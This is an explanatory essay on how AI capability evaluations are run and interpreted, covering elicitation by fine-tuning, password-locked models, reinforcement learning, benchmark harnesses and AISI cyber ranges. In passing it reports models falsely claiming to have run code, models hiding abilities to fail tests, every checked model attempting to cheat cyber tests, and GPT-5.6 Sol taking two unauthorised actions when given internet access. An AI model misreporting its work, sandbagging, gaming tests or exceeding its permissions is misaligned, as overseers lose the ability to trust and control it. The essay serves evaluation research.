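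The test also worked on models that nobody had tampered with. Other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on examples of each behaviour, changing 5% of the parameters in a small set of add-on weights. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level that training all the add-on weights produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. Similarly, Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model known to express distress in long conversations, learned to express it from the first reply after training changed 15 to 25% of its add-on weights. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which are about the same size, did not match their own fully trained levels when training changed the same share.

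If full fine-tuning would give almost any comparable model the same behaviour, a demonstration that follows it is weak evidence about the model that the developer started with. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for.

### Abilities that researchers hid

Most of these experiments leave some doubt about what the original model could do. Researchers can remove the doubt by hiding an ability themselves and then trying to get it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model on maths or programming problems unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the models solved the problems as well as they had before.

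They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, and a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore it fully. Unlocking one ability often unlocked others, even some behind different passwords, and demonstrations of one skill could hardly have taught the model an unrelated one. Reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's attempts.

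These results gave evaluators a reason to fine-tune a model before concluding that it could not do something. But Greenblatt and colleagues had installed the lock by fine-tuning, which may have made it unusually easy to undo the same way. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested models built to be harder to unlock. Clever prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning did. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have reported that these models could not write the programs.

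### Abilities that nobody taught

The opposite experiment is to avoid training a model on a skill and then test how much of the skill it has anyway. Marosi and Antal (2026) did this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using models that learn chess from game records. They removed replies to check from the training signal. A player whose king is in check must end the threat at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The models still saw these replies in the records but were never trained to predict them.

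A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, against 2% for a model with normal training. By that measure it had not learned the rule. Yet among the legal replies, the one it rated most likely matched the human's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for normal training and 30% for chance. Even models trained only on games without checks came close to normal on this measure. They had evidently learned from the rest of chess what a good reply looks like.

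The researchers then restored the missing training signal. Starting from their most advanced checkpoints, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short warm-up that included none of the restored material. Early in this training, the model mostly learned to stop ignoring the check, and its ranking of the legal replies did not change.

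Changing the model partly added an ability and partly revealed one. The new data taught the model that it must respond to a check, but the model could already judge how to respond. Many real cases of fine-tuning are probably mixed in this way, which would explain why both sides of a dispute can find evidence.

To test whether an advanced model simply learns anything faster, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule that shuffled the names of the moves in a fixed way, so that the correct response to a check was an arbitrary label. New models needed almost exactly as much data for the false rule as for the true one, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much. Most of the saving in data was therefore specific to chess as people play it. They also found that recovery took little data in a 7-billion-parameter text model trained on data from which they had removed nearly all of the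 programming language Rust.

The models also needed less of the missing data as they progressed on everything else. An ability that takes substantial training to add today may take only a little in a later model, even if its developer withholds the same data.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

The best-known dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use heavily to improve reasoning. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it is not obvious where a new ability would come from. Counting bits helps little, because each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit but a large training run contains millions of verdicts. EDL cannot yet resolve the dispute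 either, because Donoway and colleagues worked it out only for training on examples with correct labels.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave the original model more chances. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and average this quantity over the problems:

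1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures.

A hypothetical example shows why k, the number of attempts, matters. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the original solves about 5%. The original model reaches 60% at about 18 attempts and over 99% at 100 attempts, while the trained model remains at 60%. Training has made the model far more useful but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

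Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in real models, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, an original model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. Several training algorithms gave similar results. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made existing reasoning more frequent but did not add to it. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

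One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Somebody who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the original models' rare successes. Most of the problems they checked had at least one solution with valid reasoning. But they checked only a few problems by hand, which isn't enough to show how much luck contributed to the rest.

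In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky answers by counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems at every k they tried, up to 1,024. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

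Another reply is that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On tasks the original model already did well, training added little to what it could solve with many attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding.

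Other evidence also supports the view that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen models could often complete that test's questions from their opening words, which suggests that part of what the training brought out was memory.

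More recent work makes the two positions look less opposed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the source of the earlier thresholds for "effectively impossible" and "reliable", used reinforcement learning to train models on single steps of algebra and then tested them on problems that chained several steps together. Success on the long problems depended closely on the success rates of the steps. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and has less than a 1% chance of solving it even once in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will solve this practically impossible problem 36% of the time, although it has learned no new steps.

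Pass@k can therefore miss an ability that a little training would bring out. In an example outside reinforcement learning, Marosi and Antal trained a model on a notation for molecules without training it to produce the symbol that closes a ring of atoms. Where that symbol belonged, the model gave it an average probability of 0.0004. If the probability were the same everywhere, 256 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing the symbol at least once. After two small updates with the missing training restored, the probability was 0.36.

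On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often makes existing solutions more frequent, and that long runs on unfamiliar tasks can also make a model reliable at things it practically never did before. Whether the second effect counts as a new ability depends on how rare a success must be for the ability to count as absent. The resources needed to get a success are a better guide to latent capability than whether the ability counts as new. Someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise a correct answer can use an ability that appears once in 30 attempts. An ability that appears only after months of training on thousands of processors is latent at most for a large developer.

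### Checks that an assessor can run

When the original model is available, the most useful way to check whether fine-tuning added an ability is to fine-tune a weaker model in the same way. If the fifty immunology examples lift a strong model to 90% and leave a weak one at 27%, the examples did not supply the knowledge of immunology. If both reach 90%, the examples probably contain a shortcut or much of the answer. Shao and colleagues learned much more from the failure of random rewards on Llama than they could have from Qwen alone.

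The comparison needs care because a stronger model may also learn faster. Marosi and Antal's false rule is a good template for a control. The assessor invents a task of the same form and difficulty whose answers are arbitrary, such as the immunology questions with their option labels scrambled by a fixed scheme. If a strong model learns the arbitrary task just as quickly, it has shown only that it learns fast.

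Testing on held-out tasks of a different kind shows how far the change generalizes. New questions of the same kind are not enough, because a shortcut works on those too. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never trained on checks and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to a check by a knight, which a player cannot block by putting a piece in the way. On new checks by knights, the probability that the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, it fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. An assessor who tested only on checks by knights would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to answer checks in general. Wide transfer of the sort that Greenblatt and colleagues saw with passwords would have been better evidence of a hidden general skill.

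Changing what a test question contains can reveal the same weakness. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six models that match pictures to descriptions, using pictures labelled with a name and a list of visible features. When the test descriptions also gave both, the median score rose from 74 to 86%. When the descriptions gave only the features, it fell from 30 to 28%. The models had become better at using names but no better at recognising an object from its features. A different training method, which kept names and features apart and often dropped the name, raised the score without names to 45%. Onda and colleagues describe this as acquiring an ability beyond the original model's. However, the higher score could also mean that the training elicited an ability the model already had,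 and they did not run a control that could tell the two apart.

The remaining check is to plot performance against the amount of training, such as after 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 examples. A jump after the first few examples followed by a plateau suggests elicitation, while a slow start followed by a long climb suggests teaching. Before interpreting a jump, the assessor should check that the model hasn't just learned to reply with a single letter, perhaps by seeing whether examples with random answers also produce the jump. Plotting a weaker model's curve on the same axes makes the shape much easier to interpret. Measuring after only one amount of training is risky because a difference may not show up there. In Kane and colleagues' results, the difference between the models was clear in the middle of the range but faint or absent at the ends.

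A curve can also show an ability that appeared and then faded. In one run, Onda and colleagues trained a model on bird pictures and tested it on species from another collection, using features without names. Training on names alone raised its score from about 14% to roughly 16 to 18%, but the gain had almost vanished in the version that was best at naming birds. Someone who tested only that version would have concluded that the training had never added anything.

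## Whose result is it when a model has special software or extra computing power?

A new harness or a bigger computing budget can raise a model's score as much as fine-tuning can. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published both scores on the day OpenAI launched the model.

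ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. The player takes turns in an unfamiliar environment and has to work out even the goal by exploring (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

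A model's score depends on how its actions compare with this baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games Astra solved. People can solve every game, but not everyone solves each one, so 100% is not an ordinary person's score. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### What each harness supplies

A game can last for hundreds of actions, and the harness determines what information the model receives before each one. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to record.

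OpenAI had complained about this arrangement in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

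The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it summarises the earlier part instead of cutting it off, a method OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

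| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

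ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run. The Standard scores are a reason for some caution about that, because Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. The two headline scores are also each the best of six. That hardly matters with the adapter, where the worst run reached 96.7%, but a customer who chose the wrong setting with the Standard harness would get much less than 62.7%.

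ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons because every provider's model faces the same interface. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. According to a footnote, OpenAI's harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch and said that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the company did not formally make that claim in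 its launch materials. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

One reading is that the harness accounts for a good part of the result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the bottom row of the table. With no reasoning effort, Astra in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't fully explain the gap, since a model set to do no reasoning presumably has little to preserve. Keeping a fuller record of the game probably helped too.

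The opposite reading is based on how people use the model. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, both retain reasoning and use compaction. If so, the Standard harness tests Astra under conditions that most customers never encounter. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter contains no advice about the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

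Both readings are partly right, and Sol's results help show how far. With the two settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The settings helped this older model considerably but left it far below Astra's 99.9%. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize keeps private. Still, it is hard to believe that the harness alone produced Astra's score.

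We can't divide the credit exactly from these figures. Going from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and switching to the adapter adds another 37. If we switch the harness first, using Sol's results on the public games, the harness adds only 25 points and the new model about 60. The harness adds more points for a model that can make good use of its memory, so its share of the credit depends on which model we put in it. Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a fixed piece of scaffolding counts as part of the model, so the whole 99.9% would belong to the combination. That seems fair as long as the claim is also about the combination.

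The Standard score supports the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar games much better than Sol when both must rely on their own notes. The adapter score supports the claim that Astra, with the memory features OpenAI provides, learns such games in about as few actions as people do. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

A buyer choosing between companies might reasonably test each company's model in that company's own harness, since that is closer to the product the company sells. A researcher who wants to know which model learns better needs to test both in the same harness.

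A comparison that mixes the two harnesses supports neither claim. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when Astra's score on the matching harness was 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* could lead readers to the same mistake. ARC Prize has said it will report both harnesses, clearly labelled, but this summary table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%.

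By late November 2026 the same column had GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, again with no harness named. These scores are too close to the ceiling to rank the leading models. The benchmark still separates them from others, such as an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, though the harness could also explain some of that gap.

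### The o3 preview

An earlier OpenAI model had caused a similar argument about computing power. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, about a preview of a reasoning model called o3. The benchmark then was ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

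The preview scored 75.7% when it drew six samples, or separate lines of reasoning, for each task. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated that the six-sample setting cost about $20 a task, which implies roughly $3,400 a task for the larger one. The following spring it raised its estimates about tenfold because it had decided that the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time was a better guide. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on them, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the training had helped.

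OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, well below the preview's scores in December. At high effort, it failed to return an answer too often for ARC Prize to give a score. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the one in the preview, with less computing power behind it and tuning for use in products. The cause of the drop is unclear, since the model, its training and its computing budget had all changed.

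Although the preview was a poor guide to what OpenAI would sell four months later, it gave a fairly good idea of what would be ordinary within two years. The leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and in August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored 87.5%, the same as the preview's best result. These scores may exaggerate the progress in reasoning, because developers have had years to prepare for this kind of puzzle.

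### What a gold medal meant in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had scored 35 by solving five of the six problems.

OpenAI said that its experimental model had worked within the contest's time limits, without the internet or other tools, and that three former medallists had graded its proofs. Google DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators grade the proofs from its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Their grading is better evidence that the proofs were correct, but the company noted that the coordinators had not validated the system or the process behind the proofs. It said that the model explored many possible solutions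 in parallel before answering. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. Neither company published how much computing it had used.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an Olympiad gold medal at 13, warned against comparing such results with those of pupils unless somebody other than the competitors had set the test conditions. He imagined a human team whose leader bends the rules. The leader might allow several days for each problem or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The pupils might have textbooks, computer algebra and the internet, or all six might work on the same problem and share their dead ends. The leader might steer them away from unpromising approaches, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The pupils would still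 have written every proof, but Tao thought that a team unable to win bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these conditions. If each pupil had a 20% chance of solving a problem, submitting the best of six solutions would give the team a 74% chance, provided that the pupils worked independently and the leader could recognise a correct proof.

Time limits are also less restrictive for a computer. A pupil has only four and a half hours to think, but in that time a laboratory can run a thousand copies of a model side by side. Tao compared this to putting the pupils in an expensive machine in which months or years pass during the exam. So we learn little from being told that a model kept to the time limit unless the laboratory also says how many copies it ran.

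Results from a commercial model that anybody could use showed how much the arrangement could matter. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, gave the same six problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem and picked the best itself. It averaged 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a harness that made it check and correct its proofs repeatedly, and reported that it solved five of the six. In the first version of their work, they had also suggested induction to the model for one problem and analytic geometry for another, which is very close to what Tao's team leader does.

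The laboratories' medals therefore show that their systems could produce five correct proofs in the time allowed, but not that a model would beat a gold medallist under equal conditions. It is not obvious what equal conditions would be for a pupil and a model running in a data centre.

### Can a customer get the same result?

A customer needs to know whether the configuration that succeeded is for sale. The configuration that won Google DeepMind's medal was mostly unavailable to customers. In August 2025, Google gave that version to a small group of mathematicians, while subscribers to its most expensive plan got a faster version that reached only bronze standard in Google's own tests.

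Astra does better on this point, although press accounts conflict. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call. TNW appears to be right about customers, because OpenAI names the settings and recommends them to developers, and ARC Prize says its public testing code covers both harnesses. A rival company can't attach OpenAI's features to its own model, but that matters more for comparing companies than for using Astra. OpenAI also warns that output in its tests can differ slightly from that of ChatGPT, which has other instructions and tools.

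A claim about the result should also state its price. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 at retail prices. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 per completed game. The money spent on that one run would have paid for more than a thousand completed games. ARC Prize also makes a comparison that is even less favorable to the machine, counting only the electricity a brain would use, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Because that compares a company's retail price with only the energy cost of a person, the testers' pay is the more useful figure for a buyer.

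All twelve Astra runs also cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's current testing policy. An equally expensive model held to that limit would not have had the same opportunity.

Extra software can cost less than extra computing power. The adapter's best run was 28% cheaper than the best Standard run. Across the games and effort levels that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. In the o3 preview, using 172 times as much computing power raised the score by about 12 percentage points. Whether such a gain is worth the money depends on the job. A company might pay thousands of dollars for a proof it needs once, but not for every customer question. Prices also change quickly, so a claim about cost should include a date.

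Even a cheap, public harness can fail to show a standing capability if its builder designed it around the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 environment the builders knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. The builders had evidently worked out much of the first environment themselves, so the 97.1% is largely their result.

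This makes it difficult to judge several impressive results from outside developers. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a verified score of 30.16%. Strands Agents says the same model reached 99.95% and completed every level with its harness software. The company is advertising its own product, and it matters a great deal whether its engineers had seen the games beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that can build a working program of each game's rules and test it against what happens. Tycho scored 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game. ARC Prize does not normally verify these entries, and anyone can study the public games before building a harness for them. The harness may be general, but only a test on new games would show whether it is.

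Astra's adapter score is more reliable because ARC Prize ran the test itself, on games it does not publish, with memory features that OpenAI built for other work. That is good evidence that Astra can learn new games of this type. The evidence about other kinds of tasks is mixed. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 64.6% to Sol's 22.4% on a scientific computing benchmark, and 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on an office automation benchmark. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Astra got 61.2 and Sol 60.9, a much smaller gap than the puzzle games alone would suggest.

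## What do tests with safeguards or defenders removed show?

A company choosing software wants test results for the product on sale, but someone worried about misuse needs results for whatever version an attacker could get. Attackers may steal a model's weights, download them if the developer publishes them, or find wording that gets past a refusal. Evaluators therefore often test a model with its safeguards switched off, even though no customer receives it that way.

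Evaluators also test models on simulated computer networks that nobody is defending. An attacker might well remove a safeguard, so removing it can make the test more like a real attack. Removing the defenders is different because they work for the victim and an attacker can't dismiss them.

### The attacker's conditions as the standard

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. First, the developer's own staff may modify the model, as may others if the weights are published or stolen. Second, even if the weights are secure, many users trying different prompts and tools may find something the evaluators missed. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail a particular test while keeping most of the ability, which is harder to hide from evaluators who try to elicit it.

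The evaluators first improve the model and its harness on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work for almost any task. A bug that cuts off the instructions is spurious, and so is an ethical refusal, which a little fine-tuning would probably remove. Evaluators may fix such a failure and run the task again, or count it as a success. A "real" failure, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical idea, still counts as a failure unless they managed to fix it on the practice tasks. Other failures have a fix that helps with some tasks and hurts with others. For instance, making an agent check every step reduces mistakes but may use up its computing budget.

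How evaluators treat refusals can greatly change the result. The earlier model refused 60 of 100 tasks and succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Counting every refusal as a success gives it 96%, which is too high unless it would have succeeded at every task it refused. Fixing the refusals and rerunning the tasks takes longer but avoids guessing how the model would have done.

METR admitted that it had not yet done a full evaluation this way and described its advice as informed guesswork. It suggested that evaluators check the procedure by trying it on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they already know, or by asking another team to try to get much better results from the same model.

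The standard also depends on who the attacker is. A customer can reword a prompt but can't switch off the company's filters. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model and run it without the filters, but needs expensive hardware. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. A state weapons programme starts near the top and a novice near the bottom, so the same model can help one a lot and the other hardly at all.

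A test with the filters off therefore matches the thief's situation and may exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do. Any exaggeration is smaller if customers can get round the filters. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique for defeating the protections of even the best-defended systems, according to its publications list.

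### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

Testing a model under an attacker's conditions is easiest to justify for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone can fine-tune such a model and run it without filters, and the developer can't take it back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release in August 2025. They wanted to find out how much harm a skilled misuser could do with the model, and at that point OpenAI could still decide not to publish it.

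OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, which was available only through its own services, and with open-weight models from other developers. The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

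It hardly matters here whether the fine-tuning elicited abilities or taught them, because an attacker with the weights could do either. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to produce a model more dangerous than o3 is good evidence about what others could have done in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because people can keep working on published weights with better methods and data. The comparison shows that the release added little to what was already available, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless.

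A developer can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. That fits Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, in which an advanced model needed very little data to recover what the researchers had withheld.

### A company network with nobody on guard

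AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours.

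AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

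In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had earlier counted 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as reliable as GPT-5.5, since the 95% intervals for 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 overlap widely. Even a real doubling could come from a small improvement at each of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish about three attempts in ten, and one that got each right 98.4% of the time would finish about six.

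A long chain of steps also makes failures harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI says that neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and that models weren't penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. To use an invented figure, suppose a real security team had a 5% chance at each of the 32 steps of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The intruder would get through every step unnoticed only 19% of the time, so a model that otherwise finished 60% of its attempts would finish about 12%. A model with a reason to avoid detection might be harder to notice, but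 Mythos Preview had no such reason in these tests, so its results can't show how well it could avoid detection.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, vulnerable, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The range's lack of defenders is no reason to discount the result for a firm with nobody watching its network, since that firm is in much the same position.

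### A network built to resist attack

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with strict access controls and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The designers had not planted a route through it.

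Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, failed every time on the hardened range. The Decoder had reported in the summer that Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, which is undefended. That success evidently did not carry over, so AISI's caution in April was justified.

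GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate there at about 74%. But the runs were all on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. There was no security team to respond to alerts, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside,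 which will show how much the mistake helped.

Other conditions made the task harder or less realistic. The models worked without human guidance or internet access. The network had no real users and no neglected old machines, both of which often give attackers a way in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI treats the results as a minimum for what the models can do. That is reasonable for an attack that starts inside the network, but it may overstate their ability to carry out one that starts outside.

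The lack of internet access is partly a safety measure. According to OpenAI, in an earlier exercise AISI turned off Sol's filters to measure its underlying ability and gave it live internet access to make its situation more like a human attacker's. Sol then took two actions that nobody had authorised. A perfectly realistic hacking test would put real systems at risk, and CSIS argues that evaluators should not attempt one.

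Cheating is also hard to define in a hacking test. AISI warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test, and found that every model it checked for cheating had tried it. But exploiting other people's mistakes is much of what hackers do, so a model that takes advantage of a badly configured router has shown a real skill, even if it hasn't shown that it could do the harder task the designers intended.

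Haigh said that Zero Energy did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Both can be true because a model that fails against every well-guarded bank may still succeed against many less careful firms.

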